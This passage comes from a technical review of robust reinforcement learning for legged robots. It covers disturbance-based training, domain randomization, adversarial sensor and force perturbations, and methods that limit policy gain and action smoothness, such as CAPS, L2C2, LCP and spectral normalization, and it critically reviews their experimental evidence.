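Cha and colleagues make the extra torque depend on what the robot is doing. At the start of each episode, they give a small neural network random weights and never train it. The network takes in the robot's orientation, velocities, accelerations, joint angles, torques and contact forces, and outputs up to 50 N·m of extra torque for each joint and up to 80 N of extra force on the trunk. Each random network acts as an unknown but consistent error in the physics, like a joint that always sticks at the same angle.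 The policy did not learn a proper gait unless the team left half of the simulated robots undisturbed.

They compared this method with ordinary domain randomization and ERFI. On unusually soft simulated ground, only the new policies could walk. When the joints had springs that were absent from all the policies' training, the new method and ERFI succeeded and domain randomization failed. The real TOCABI then walked at 0.4 m/s across a slightly uneven and slippery laboratory floor. Policies from all three training runs of the new method succeeded, compared with two of three for domain randomization and none for ERFI.

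ERFI beat domain randomization in one simulated test and lost to it on hardware, so success against one invented error is weak evidence of success against real ones. Three runs per method is also a small sample, and none of these tests included a push or a sensor fault. ERFI may still prepare a robot for wind better than training with kicks does. If the robot walks with a regular gait, the force on its trunk keeps returning to similar values for the whole episode, whereas a kick lasts only a moment.

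### Dropout in place of sensor noise

Training with random torques doesn't automatically prepare a policy for bad sensors. In *Roll-Drop* (Campanaro, De Martini and colleagues, 2023), an A1 quadruped trained with random torques (ERFI) succeeded in fewer than 40% of simulated runs when each sensor reading was randomly off by up to 25%. A policy trained with the paper's new method, also called Roll-Drop, succeeded in 80%.

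Roll-Drop uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network. Researchers normally apply dropout during weight updates to prevent overfitting, but Roll-Drop applies it only while the simulated robot gathers experience. Switching off units slightly alters the robot's actions and leads it into states it would otherwise not visit, from which it learns to recover.

Dropout turns off each of the layer's 256 units with a probability of 0.01% at each step, so one unit is off about every 39 steps, or 0.8 seconds. Training diverged when the team raised the probability to 0.025%. When they applied dropout during the weight updates instead, probabilities of 1% and above produced a robot that stood still, which avoided the penalty for falling and still earned some reward.

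The noise test was easier than it looks, because the errors were proportional to the readings:

reading = true value × (1 + e), with e between −0.25 and 0.25

The noise therefore leaves a value of zero unchanged. When the robot is upright, the two numbers that describe its tilt are close to zero, so the noise barely changed the information it needs most for balance. The robot also had to walk only one metre without falling for a trial to count as a success.

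The comparison also leaves out policies trained with ordinary sensor noise, which is the method Roll-Drop is meant to replace. On the real A1, the team lowered the motors' stiffness from 20 in training to 15 and did not add sensor noise. The Roll-Drop policy kept its balance, while the policy trained without any randomization couldn't stand. Roll-Drop takes little effort to try, but this evidence doesn't justify removing measured noise from training.

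### An oscillating bridge

A standard list of randomized parameters can leave out a kind of disturbance. In *Bridge the Gap*, Stasica, Bick and colleagues sent a Unitree Go2 quadruped across a 13-metre test bridge that bounces up and down about twice a second. They trained 15 policies in simulation, covering five gaits under three conditions. One condition used a rigid bridge. The other two used an oscillating bridge, and the robot was rewarded for keeping a constant height above the moving surface in one and above the ground below in the other. Training for all 15 policies included pushes, sensor noise, and random friction, mass and delay.

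The oscillating bridge moved at 0.75 to 7.5 cycles per second in training. To keep it from throwing the robot into the air, the team limited the surface's acceleration to that of gravity, g. At a frequency f, this allows an amplitude of

A_max = g / (2πf)²

which is 6.2 centimetres at 2 Hz and 4 millimetres at 7.5 Hz. They then tested the policies in simulation at 2 Hz with a stated amplitude of 10 centimetres. That would give a peak acceleration of 15.8 m/s², well over the training limit. Either the test went beyond the training range or the 10 centimetres is the total travel.

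In that test, the robot trained on the rigid bridge moved slowly and drifted sideways so quickly that it would have fallen off within ten seconds. The robots trained on moving bridges walked nearly straight, but they drifted when the bridge was still. On the real bridge, where an operator corrected any drift, they also moved more steadily than the robot trained on the rigid bridge. The average force on the feet was lowest for the policies rewarded for keeping a constant height above the moving surface. The team trained each policy only once and left one gait out of the real tests because it was too unstable.

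Wind is more like this bridge than like a kick, because it persists and has its own rhythm. The drift on still ground also suggests that a policy trained only in wind may walk worse in calm air. Switching the wind on in only half of the episodes, as Habel and colleagues do, is a simple precaution.

### A quadruped that walked without randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), Xie, Da and colleagues challenged the assumption that policies need randomization. They trained a Laikago quadruped to trot and pace in a simulator with fixed physics, and the policies worked on the real robot without adjustment. Earlier work with the same robot model had failed to transfer similar gaits directly.

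The policies handled disturbances beyond the ranges that others used for training. In simulation, the trotting robot carried 9 kg of extra weight and withstood a sideways push of 50 N for five seconds. A steady wind of 16.5 m/s would exert the same force on an assumed drag area of 0.3 m², so this test represents wind better than most push tests do. The pass criterion was lenient, though, because the robot only had to stay up for ten seconds and could ignore its commanded speed.

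Xie and colleagues suspected that two design choices explained the earlier failure. Their own policy received an estimate of body velocity, and their motor controllers were soft, with a k_p of 40 compared with 220 in the earlier work. They removed each of these features in turn and then tried to recover the lost performance with randomization. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Policy | Longest delay survived | Largest 5-second side push | On the real robot |
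|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, standard design | 17 ms | 43 N | Worked |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | 12 ms | 22 N | Failed |
| Same, with randomization | 38 ms | 13 N | Failed |
| Trot, standard design | 17 ms | 50 N | Worked |
| Trot, stiff motors (k_p = 160) | 17 ms | 18 N | Failed |
| Same, with randomization | 41 ms | 12 N | Failed |

Randomization, which included delays of up to 20 milliseconds, more than doubled the delay that the robots survived. It didn't improve their resistance to pushes and may have reduced it, although results varied considerably between runs. A reduction would fit the one-variable robot, where a delay lowers the highest stable gain and a lower gain resists wind less. The real Laikago's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so it didn't need the extra tolerance.

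Adding pushes to the training also failed to make up for the missing velocity estimate, and the pacing robot still fell sideways. When the robot did have the estimate, bias in it made the robot drift when told to step in place. When the team added a constant to the measured sideways velocity, the robot walked in the opposite direction at a matching speed, just as the one-variable robot leans in the direction opposite to its sensor's bias.

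Xie and colleagues concluded that engineers should randomize only parameters that are uncertain and that matter. Delay can be one of them. A policy trained with only the delay randomized, up to 20 milliseconds, withstood a delay of 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the robot.

Later teams have kept randomization, although Wang and colleagues warn that too much can make policies overly conservative and hinder learning. How well a policy works without randomization also depends on the robot. Xie and colleagues' trotting robot tolerated a fall in motor stiffness from 40 to 27, but the A1 in the Roll-Drop experiment couldn't stand after a smaller relative change. TOCABI's 100-to-1 gears make the torque at its joints hard to predict. Xie and colleagues expected that other robots and faster motions might need more randomization.

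The advice to randomize selectively has held up better than the idea of not randomizing at all. Ranges should be wide for quantities nobody has measured and narrow for those that are easy to measure, such as mass and delay. For example, the manufacturer's figure for the Laikago robot's body mass was typically within 5% of the true value, yet other teams commonly varied such masses by 20%.

### What too much randomization costs

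The most visible drawback of randomization is that it makes policies more cautious. When Xie and colleagues trained the standard trotting policy with randomization, its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot.

The one-variable robot shows how this happens. Suppose the real sensor noise and the steady wind are equally large, so that the best gain is 1.05. If the training noise is three times too strong, the best gain in simulation is only 0.64. On the real robot, that gain reduces the lean from noise by a third but increases the lean from wind by 69%. If the training wind is three times too strong instead, the best gain in simulation rises to 1.47, which reduces the real robot's lean from wind by 30% but increases its lean from noise by 54%. Adding stronger pushes to the training without realistic sensor noise is likely to have a similar result, a policy that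 resists pushes better but reacts too strongly to sensor noise.

Heavy noise on one input can also teach the policy to ignore that input. This did no harm when Raffin and colleagues added noise to an input that SAC didn't need, but it hurts performance when the input matters, as the can's position did for Malili's robot arms.

Third, random pushes waste simulation time. The policy learns nothing new from weak pushes, and overwhelming ones end the episode before it can respond. Even a well-chosen range gives few useful samples late in training. Suppose only a force above 80 N, within 30 degrees of one direction, can topple a robot. If the program draws forces uniformly from 0 to 100 N and directions uniformly in three dimensions, only about one push in 75 will meet both conditions, and that push must also arrive at a vulnerable moment in the stride. In Long and colleagues' experiments, even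 the curriculum of random pushes produced a weaker policy than chosen pushes did.

### Training against the worst sensor error

Random sensor noise has the same weakness, because independent errors mostly cancel. Suppose a policy has 47 inputs, like the T1's, and an action has the same gain J with respect to each. If each reading can be wrong by at most ε, the worst combination of errors shifts the action by 47Jε. Independent random errors within the same limits typically shift it by about 4Jε.

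Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, built a training method around the worst combination. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard description of a task by its states, actions, rewards and rules for the next state, and add an adversary ν that falsifies the observation:

ν(s) must lie in B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε }

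a(t) is drawn from π( · | ν(s(t)) )

s(t+1) is drawn from P( · | s(t), a(t) )

Here π is the policy, which gives a probability distribution over actions, and P now stands for the physics. The adversary affects only the second line, so the next state still depends on the true state and the action, as it does with a faulty sensor.

The harm is limited by how far the adversary can shift the action distribution. Let D be the largest total variation distance between π( · | s) and π( · | ŝ), meaning the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the long-term values of two actions differ by at most R/(1 − γ), so a shift of D costs at most D·R/(1 − γ) in one step. The adversary can do this at every step, and the discounted losses add up to

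lost return ≤ D R / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the highest possible return is 100. A 1% shift in the action probabilities gives a bound of 100, so the guarantee is uninformative for most real policies. It is more useful as a reason to keep D small during training.

The method does this with an extra penalty:

total loss = PPO loss + κ · max over ŝ in B(s) of KL( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another measure of the difference between two distributions. For a policy that adds Gaussian exploration noise of fixed size σ to a computed action μ, it equals ‖μ(s) − μ(ŝ)‖² / (2σ²). The term therefore penalizes the policy's gain in its most sensitive direction. To find the worst ŝ, the program takes a few gradient steps or calculates an upper limit on how much the network's output can change.

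The weight κ needs its own curriculum. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which applies the method to route planning, keeps κ at zero for the first part of training, then raises it linearly and finally holds it constant. This lets the policy learn the task before the penalty discourages it from reacting.

Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment at least 15 times, far more than is usual in work on legged robots. On some tasks, such as controlling a simulated humanoid, training with the penalty consistently outperformed the baseline. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trains both the controller and the adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary can then learn disturbances that have little immediate effect but cause a fall later, whereas the one-step penalty doesn't account for delayed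 effects.

Later work on continuous control has mostly reduced the computation these methods need or refined the theory. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) extends them to algorithms that reuse stored experience and replaces the alternating training of policy and adversary with a virtual version. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the 2020 theory to derive new robustness bounds. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) concentrates the errors on the most influential inputs and reports that training against them makes a policy more robust.

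*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) studies how removing weights from the network affects the bounds. It measures robustness by the gap between a policy's value with and without the adversary. A controller with a small gap can still perform badly. For example, a network with all its weights removed would have no gap, but it couldn't make the robot walk.

*RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark for robust learning, sets the limit ε to 0.05 for a two-legged walker, 0.075 for a hopper and 0.15 for a cheetah. These values apply to normalized observations, so they are fractions of how much each input normally varies. If a robot's roll angle varies by 5 degrees, a limit of 0.05 allows an error of 0.25 degrees, less than half of the noise in Al Tasim and Sun's sensor model. If a joint speed varies by 5 rad/s, the same limit allows an error of 0.25 rad/s, a quarter of the noise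 in the table of training ranges. On a real robot, each sensor should have its own limit based on its measured error.

### A learned opponent that pushes the robot

Long and colleagues train a second network, the disturber, as an adversary that applies forces to the robot. It receives the robot's state and chooses a force on the body of up to 100 N in any direction. They train the disturber to increase a cost C, which is the highest possible task reward minus the actual one. The task reward covers following the command and holding the right posture and height.

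An unrestricted disturber would always push as hard as it can. This one maximizes

Σ γ₂^t [ C(t) − η ‖d(t)‖ ]

where γ₂ is its discount factor, ‖d‖ the size of the force and η a price per newton. A strong push pays off only if it does damage in proportion, which steers the disturber toward moments and directions in which the robot is weak.

The policy maximizes its usual reward under the constraint

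E[ η ‖d(t)‖ − C(t) + V(s(t)) − V(s(t+1)) ] > 0

Here V is the predicted future cost. Without the two V terms, the cost at every step would have to stay below η times the force. With them, the robot may exceed that limit briefly if it moves to a state with better prospects. The program turns the constraint into an extra term in the objective and raises the term's weight whenever the policy violates it. It also updates the price during training:

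η ← 0.9 η + 0.1 (total cost / total force)

The name comes from H-infinity control, a classical method that limits the ratio of a system's error to the disturbance causing it, for every possible disturbance. The learned version guarantees less. If the constraint holds in every state the robot visits, summing it over time shows that the average cost is at most η times the average force. The proof then applies the same bound to the totals, but the sum leaves a remainder that can be as large as the highest value of V. The bound also covers only the forces the disturber chooses. It can't hold for every force, because a walking robot makes some tracking errors even in still air, so the ratio of cost to force grows without limit as the force approaches zero.

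The experiments compared four versions: one with both the disturber and the constraint, one with only the disturber, one with only the constraint, and a baseline trained with random forces under a curriculum. Each walked at 1 m/s over slopes, stairs and blocks of random height, with 32 runs per test.

- **Random forces of 0 to 100 N, redrawn at every control step.** The full method matched the baseline on slopes and did better on stairs and blocks, although the baseline had trained on exactly this disturbance. The version without the constraint failed immediately on every terrain.
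- **Pushes of 150 N for half a second, every four seconds.** The full method followed the command more closely and recovered better, especially on stairs and blocks.
- **A new disturber trained against each finished policy.** The other three versions failed at the first attack, while the full method withstood many.

The team also trained a smaller quadruped, the A1, to walk on its hind legs under disturbance forces of up to 50 N. When they then applied forces of 100 to 150 N for 0.2 seconds at a time, it fell far less often than the baseline.

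On hardware, the Aliengo climbed stairs and crossed slippery ground while people kicked it and pulled on its trunk and legs. The A1 stayed on its hind legs through pushes and collisions with heavy objects. These trials show that the policies transfer, but the forces were not measured and there was no baseline. Long and colleagues mention strong wind as a reason for the work but did not test the robots in it.

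### Worst cases and natural weather

Worst-case training exposes a controller to gusts timed for the robot's weakest moments and to the most harmful combinations of sensor errors. Real wind and sensor noise aren't selected to cause the most harm, so whether this training helps outdoors is an open question.

The best evidence for training with worst-case disturbances comes from tests with random ones. Long and colleagues' policy did at least as well under random forces as a baseline trained on such forces. Training against a disturbance network also made Maslennikov and colleagues' TopA biped far more tolerant of heavy random noise in its commands, with almost no loss of performance when the noise was light.

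But random forces that change at every step imitate wind poorly because they mostly cancel. If the program draws 50 forces a second of 0 to 100 N in random directions, the momentum they deliver along any one axis after a second is typically under 5 N·s. A steady wind force of 50 N delivers 50 N·s in the same time. Longer pushes are closer to a gust, but in recent simulated tests of the humanoid controller *HWC-Loco*, the constant forces lasted only half a second. None of this work measured how a robot trained against an adversary performs in real wind.

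The state-adversarial penalty lowers the policy's gain, which helps against white noise but not against steady wind or sensor bias. The adversary's limits allow a constant bias, but the penalty measures only the effect of that bias on a single action, not the lean that builds up over many steps. An adversary that plans over whole episodes can exploit that build-up, so training against one should protect better against constant bias.

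The type of opponent also affects the controller's gain. Training against one that pushes the robot teaches the controller to react strongly, while training against one that falsifies sensor readings teaches it to react weakly. Using only one type is the same mistake as overestimating either the wind or the sensor noise.

However, natural errors can be more adversarial than independent noise. A gust can corrupt the robot's estimates of vertical and velocity at the same time, when it needs both. Worst-case training covers such combined errors even if nobody simulated them explicitly. To resemble real weather more closely, a disturber would have to change its force gradually and push mostly sideways, and the sensor errors would have to follow from the motion it causes.

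## Limiting how sharply actions respond to observations

Training with disturbances changes a policy's gain only indirectly, by changing which behaviour earns the most reward. Engineers can also limit the gain directly, or limit how fast actions change. Methods range from filtering the policy's output to using networks whose gain cannot exceed a fixed limit.

### Filters and reward penalties

The simplest method is a low-pass filter between the policy and the motors:

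a_f(t) = β a_f(t−1) + (1 − β) a(t)

Here a(t) is the policy's output and a_f(t) is the action that the motors receive. The engineer chooses β, between 0 and 1. With β = 0.8, the filter reduces white noise in the action to a third but delays a steadily changing action by β/(1 − β) = 4 steps, or 80 milliseconds at 50 steps a second.

In a closed loop, this lag can do more harm than the noise did. The table applies the filter to the one-variable robot, whose lean grows by 5% per step without control. As before, σ is the size of the sensor noise, s the size of random gusts and d the push of a steady wind.

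| Controller | Lean from noise | Lean from gusts | Lean from steady wind | Change in action per step from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, no filter | 1.0σ | 1.0s | 1.05d | 2.4σ |
| k = 1, β = 0.8 | 0.83σ | 1.9s | 1.05d | 0.28σ |
| k = 0.8, no filter | 0.83σ | 1.03s | 1.33d | 1.7σ |

The filter makes the motor commands almost nine times smoother, which reduces wear on the hardware, but it nearly doubles the lean from gusts. Lowering the gain to 0.8 reduces the lean from noise as much as the filter does, while barely increasing the lean from gusts. Above β ≈ 0.95, which corresponds to a lag of 20 steps, no value of k keeps this robot upright. If the lean grows by 8% per step, as it does for the humanoid modelled as a pendulum, the longest tolerable lag falls to 12.5 steps, or a quarter of a second.

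A reward penalty on action changes avoids this fixed lag. Its usual form is

r_smooth = −w₁ ‖a(t) − a(t−1)‖² − w₂ ‖a(t) − 2a(t−1) + a(t−2)‖²

The first-order term, with weight w₁, penalizes every change. The second-order term, with weight w₂, penalizes only a change in the rate, so a joint target can sweep steadily without penalty from this term. *DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) sets w₂ to 0.01 for a 33 kg humanoid, in a reward that weights following the commanded velocity at 1.2.

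The second-order term can make actions much smoother. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) added this term to a first-order penalty for a simulated Unitree G1. The average change in actions fell by half for the legs and by more than half for the arms, while the velocity error rose only from 0.28 to 0.30 m/s.

The reward weights have no physical meaning, however. An engineer can't calculate from w₂ = 0.01 how fast a knee target will move, so finding a good value takes trial and error. In *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) argue for replacing both filters and smoothness rewards because they need this tedious tuning and because neither is differentiable, so the training program has to discover by trial which network weights cause the jerky actions.

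### Similar actions in similar states

If the smoothness term is part of the training loss instead of the reward, the program can calculate how each network weight affects it. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known version, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS):

total loss = RL loss + λ_T D(π(s_t), π(s_t+1)) + λ_S D(π(s_t), π(s′)), with s′ drawn from a normal distribution around s_t

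D measures the distance between two actions. The temporal term, weighted by λ_T, compares the actions in successive states. The spatial term, weighted by λ_S, compares the action in a state with the action in a randomly shifted copy of that state. The engineer chooses both weights and the size σ of the shift. The expected sensor error is a natural choice for σ. If D is the squared distance and σ is small, the spatial term averages σ² Σ J_ji², where J_ji are the entries of the policy's Jacobian, so it penalizes the gain directly.

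Mysore and colleagues showed the need for such a loss with a one-dimensional task that has no noise or complicated physics, where the best action equals the state. Ordinary training still produced a policy that jumped between extreme actions, while training with CAPS produced one close to the ideal.

*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, in experiments with CAPS, the temporal term influenced smoothness much more than the spatial term did. This is a reason for caution when the aim is to resist sensor noise, because the spatial term is the one that imitates a sensor error. In a noise-free simulator, successive states differ because the robot moved, so the temporal term mainly discourages quick reactions to real motion.

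CAPS shifts every state by the same typical amount. The locally Lipschitz continuous constraint (L2C2), which Kobayashi proposed in 2022, bases the shift on the robot's own motion:

s̃ = s + (s_next − s) ε, with a separate ε between −1 and 1 for each input

The loss then penalizes the difference between the policy's outputs at s and s̃, so the policy only has to behave consistently within the range that the robot covers in one step.

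The original L2C2 had little effect, which Kobayashi and Yamanaka traced to its implementation. The penalty's weight fell as the largest ε rose, and with many inputs the largest ε is almost always close to 1. With 47 inputs it averages 0.98, which kept the weight near its minimum, which is 1% of its maximum. The measure of distance between actions also levelled off for very different actions, so training received almost no signal where the policy jumped most. Finally, the loss averaged over all samples, including those already smooth. Their new version, L2C2-v2, corrects the weight, uses a KL divergence that doesn't level off, and prioritizes the worst samples.

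In simulation, with 20 random seeds per setting, L2C2-v2 produced smoother actions in all six combinations of three tasks and two learning algorithms, and higher returns in five. The team then trained policies for a Unitree Go2 quadruped and ran ten trials on the real robot, each with six 1.5-second velocity commands. Joint speeds, torques and mechanical work were significantly lower with L2C2-v2 than without it, and tracking error did not differ significantly. Both policies were also trained with the usual smoothness rewards, so these reductions were in addition to any from those rewards.

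When the team removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the ordinary policy fell but the L2C2-v2 policy kept its balance, so smoothing evidently doesn't have to make a robot slow to respond. The test is weaker evidence about gusts, because a new command appears in the observation immediately and a gust does not.

Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, object that both CAPS and L2C2 invent their nearby states, some of which the robot could never reach. Their method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state. A second output of the network, π_P, learns to predict the next action, and the loss keeps the actual action close to that prediction:

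L_S = ‖ π(s_t) − π_P(s_t−1) ‖²

Another term penalizes second-order changes in the action. The table shows results for two simulated robots trained with PPO. The oscillation score is the average of the frequencies in the action signal, weighted by their strength, so a lower score means smoother actions.

| Method | Hopper, return | Hopper, oscillation | Walker, return | Walker, oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
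| PPO alone | 2,902 | 1.71 | 2,654 | 1.76 |
| CAPS | 2,362 | 0.28 | 2,179 | 0.57 |
| L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.34 | 2,014 | 1.69 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.18 | 3,128 | 0.35 |

The standard deviations of the returns are around 1,000, so the differences in return are much less certain than those in oscillation. Kwak and Hwang attribute the hopper's slightly lower return to too much smoothing where the task needs rapid changes. The benefit was smaller on a simulated ANYmal walking over rough ground, where oscillation fell by 18%, from 3.50 to 2.86, and the return fell from 16.7 to 16.1.

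One advantage of ASAP for walking is that L_S doesn't penalize a leg swing that the network can predict. But the previous state doesn't predict a gust, so the loss discourages a sudden correction to one just as it discourages a reaction to a false reading. Returns on these tasks don't measure how much this impairs recovery from a push, so anyone who uses ASAP outdoors should test that separately.

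### Penalizing the gradient and normalizing the weights

Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP), the method of Chen and colleagues, need no invented states. Training maximizes

J − λ E[ ‖∇_o log π(a | o)‖² ]

where ∇_o is the gradient with respect to the observation and λ is the only setting. Chen and colleagues needed just a few lines of code to add the penalty to existing training programs, and used it on four models of humanoid.

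For a policy that adds Gaussian exploration noise of fixed size σ_a to its computed action, the expected penalty is Σ J_ji² / σ_a². Apart from constants, the spatial term of CAPS penalizes the same quantity. If training can adjust σ_a, it can reduce the penalty by increasing σ_a without lowering the policy's gain.

LCP's gradient describes only infinitesimal changes in the observation, which Kobayashi and Yamanaka consider a weakness. A policy can have a near-zero gradient at the observations it trained on and still change its action abruptly at nearby observations that sensor noise can produce. In their tests with sensor noise, a double pendulum jittered under a policy trained with LCP and one of the two algorithms. As a sensible precaution, Shen and colleagues combine LCP with the second-order reward penalty.

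Both CAPS and LCP only discourage high gain. Spectral normalization sets a limit that the network can't exceed. It divides each layer's weight matrix W by its largest singular value, σ_max(W), which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input:

W_normalized = W / σ_max(W)

If the activation functions between layers have a slope of at most 1, the network's gain is at most the product of the layers' largest singular values. Normalization sets that product to 1, and an extra coefficient can raise or lower the limit.

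A small network shows how loose this bound can be. Suppose it has two inputs, two hidden units and two actions, with weights

W₁ = [3 0; 0 1] and W₂ = [0.5 0; 0 2]

The two layers' largest singular values are 3 and 2, so their product, 6, is an upper bound on the gain. But the first input is scaled by 3 and then 0.5, for a gain of 1.5, and the second by 1 and then 2, for a gain of 2. The true gain is therefore at most 2, a third of the bound, because the second layer shrinks the direction that the first layer stretches most. An activation function such as tanh, whose slope falls below 1 for large inputs, reduces the true gain further.

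Normalization divides W₁ by 3 and W₂ by 2, which reduces the two gains to 0.25 and 0.33, although the limit is 1. Further training can align the layers' strongest directions and recover some of the lost gain, but a network with more layers can lose more. The engineer therefore has to find the coefficient by trial, even though the formula appears to guarantee a limit in known units.

A policy trained with simulated motors that respond instantly can come to rely on abrupt torque changes that real motors can't produce. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses spectral normalization to address this problem and reports performance comparable to gradient-penalty methods such as LCP. Spectral normalization also avoids the extra computation in LCP training that comes from differentiating a gradient.

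### The cost of one limit for everything

Any limit on gain also limits the reaction to a real disturbance, which is the trade-off described earlier for wind and noise. With its gain capped at 0.1, the one-variable robot takes 14 steps to halve its lean after a push, or more than a quarter of a second at 50 steps a second. With a cap below 0.05, the robot cannot balance.

On a benchmark task that rewards a four-legged robot only for speed, Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that stronger smoothing with L2C2-v2 steadily lowered the return. A single limit also has to suit every input and joint, both when the robot is standing and when it is about to trip. The smallest limit that permits a recovery step may be far too loose for quiet standing.

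One reply is to let the limit vary with the state. Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, divide the network's output by the size of its own gradient and multiply it by a learned limit K(s):

action = K(s) · g(s) / (‖∇g(s)‖ + ε)

Here g is an ordinary network and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* applies this idea to walking, with a second network that adjusts the limit to balance performance against robustness. The robot's computer must calculate a gradient at every control step, whereas spectral normalization adds no computation after training.

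A learned limit can still be too loose. On the simulated hopper trained with SAC, LipsNet alone had an oscillation score of 0.84. Adding CAPS reduced it to 0.65 and adding ASAP reduced it to 0.38, and both raised returns. In *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) likewise found that hybrid methods outperformed existing ones.

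He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, set a different limit for each direction of motion. They start from the stiffness that a push on the robot would encounter. The motor controller resists any deviation from the target angle with stiffness K_p, but the policy also moves the target when the measured angle changes. Together they give

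K_eq = K_p (I − α J)

where J holds the derivatives of the actions with respect to the joint angles, α converts an action into an angle, and I is the identity matrix. With α = 0.25, as in their experiments, consider a single joint. If J is zero, the joint is as stiff as its motor controller. If J is 2, the target moves along with the push and the stiffness falls by half. If J is −2, the policy pushes back and the stiffness rises by half.

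Reducing J to zero only brings the stiffness to K_p, so a low gain doesn't make a robot soft. He and Nakamura instead specify the greatest stiffness they want at a hand or at the centre of mass, convert it into stiffness limits for the joints, and add a loss wherever K_eq exceeds them. They also tried LCP with one limit for all directions, but reducing that limit much below 2.0 made the simulated G1 unstable.

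With a constant 40 N load on one hand, the measured stiffness was about 1,000 N/m when the limit was 1,000 N/m, and about 400 N/m when the limit was 200 N/m. Lowering the limit made the robot softer, but its stiffness was still about twice the lower limit. The printed formula also contains a mistake, since it in effect compares the stiffness with the square root of its limit. It therefore makes sense to treat the limits as settings to calibrate.

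On the real G1, the team dropped a 2.5 kg weight tied to the robot's hand. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. When the robot stepped on foam pads, the RMS of its gyroscope readings was 0.25, compared with 0.47 for the baseline. The baseline had no penalty on jerky actions, and the hardware tests did not include ordinary LCP, so these results don't show how much of the benefit came from the separate directions.

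A soft setting that helps with a sudden jerk can be a problem in steady wind. The earlier estimate for a 35 kg humanoid gave a wind load of 41 N, with 10 centimetres between the ankle and the edge of the foot. That load would shift the centre of mass by 20 centimetres if it were held with a stiffness of 200 N/m, and by 4 centimetres at 1,000 N/m. The limit covers only the policy's response to joint angles, so the policy can still respond to the tilt through its other inputs, but the engineer should test the softer setting before choosing it for a windy site.

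Panchal and colleagues instead divide the robot by body part. Their method, DeCap, allows the leg and waist actions to change by up to 20 radians per second and the arm actions by up to 5. It also limits joint acceleration, torque and speed. Once a quantity reaches 70% of its limit, training treats the episode as having a growing chance of ending at that point and losing all later reward. The limits have physical units, so the team could set them from the measured motion of an existing policy. The table gives average results for the simulated G1.

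| Method | Action rate, arms (rad/s) | Action rate, legs and waist (rad/s) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order reward penalty | 4.57 | 11.99 | 0.28 |
| First- and second-order penalties | 1.72 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| LCP | 1.76 | 8.75 | 0.28 |
| DeCap | 0.65 | 5.02 | 0.30 |

The simulated robot also returned to its commanded speed when pushed every four seconds. On the real G1, the arm action rate was 0.10 with DeCap, down from 0.25 with the two reward penalties, while the leg rate was almost unchanged at 1.03. With an unfamiliar 1.2 kg load in one hand, the robot finished every run unaided under DeCap, but an operator had to steady it under the comparison policy.

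However, DeCap limits arm joints to 1.5 radians per second, so raising an arm by 90 degrees takes about a second. That is too slow for a robot that needs to swing its arms to regain balance in a strong gust.

The last option is to leave fast corrections to an inner loop and let the policy change its targets slowly. This works well on a quadrotor, where the inner loop measures turning rates and can counter a sudden twist between policy steps. It works less well on a legged robot whose inner loops measure only joint angles. If a gust tips the whole robot over the edge of its foot, the joint angles may barely change, so only the policy can respond.

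### Damping errors over many steps

All of these methods limit the action at one moment or its change over a few steps, but they don't account for whether the body then magnifies an error. Young and Pugeault tried to reduce this magnification directly by adding a penalty to Dreamer V3, which trains its policy on a learned model's predictions.

The model's predictions are partly random. From the same starting point, the program predicts three futures, each 15 steps long, and adds up how much they differ:

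L = Σ [ Var(S_t) + Var(H_t) ]

S_t is the set of predicted states at step t, and H_t is the set of the model's internal states. Minimizing L together with the usual loss trains the policy toward motions in which small differences don't grow. The spread of the predictions serves as a proxy for the Lyapunov exponent, which would take a lot of computation to calculate during training.

| Task | Exponent, before | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, before | Reward, with penalty |
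|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

For the walking task, the change means an error doubles about every 4.9 steps instead of every 4.3, so the motion remains chaotic. But the policies tolerated noise better. When Young and Pugeault added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 to every observation, the penalty improved the reward in four of six tasks: walking, running and both pole tasks. It made little difference to the standing walker and the cheetah.

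The changes in reward under noise don't track the changes in the exponents. Of the six tasks, standing had by far the largest drop in its exponent but gained little reward, while pole swing-up gained reward even though its exponent rose. The penalty may help for another reason, perhaps because it steers the policy toward states that the model predicts well. With three training runs per task, the results could also be due to chance.

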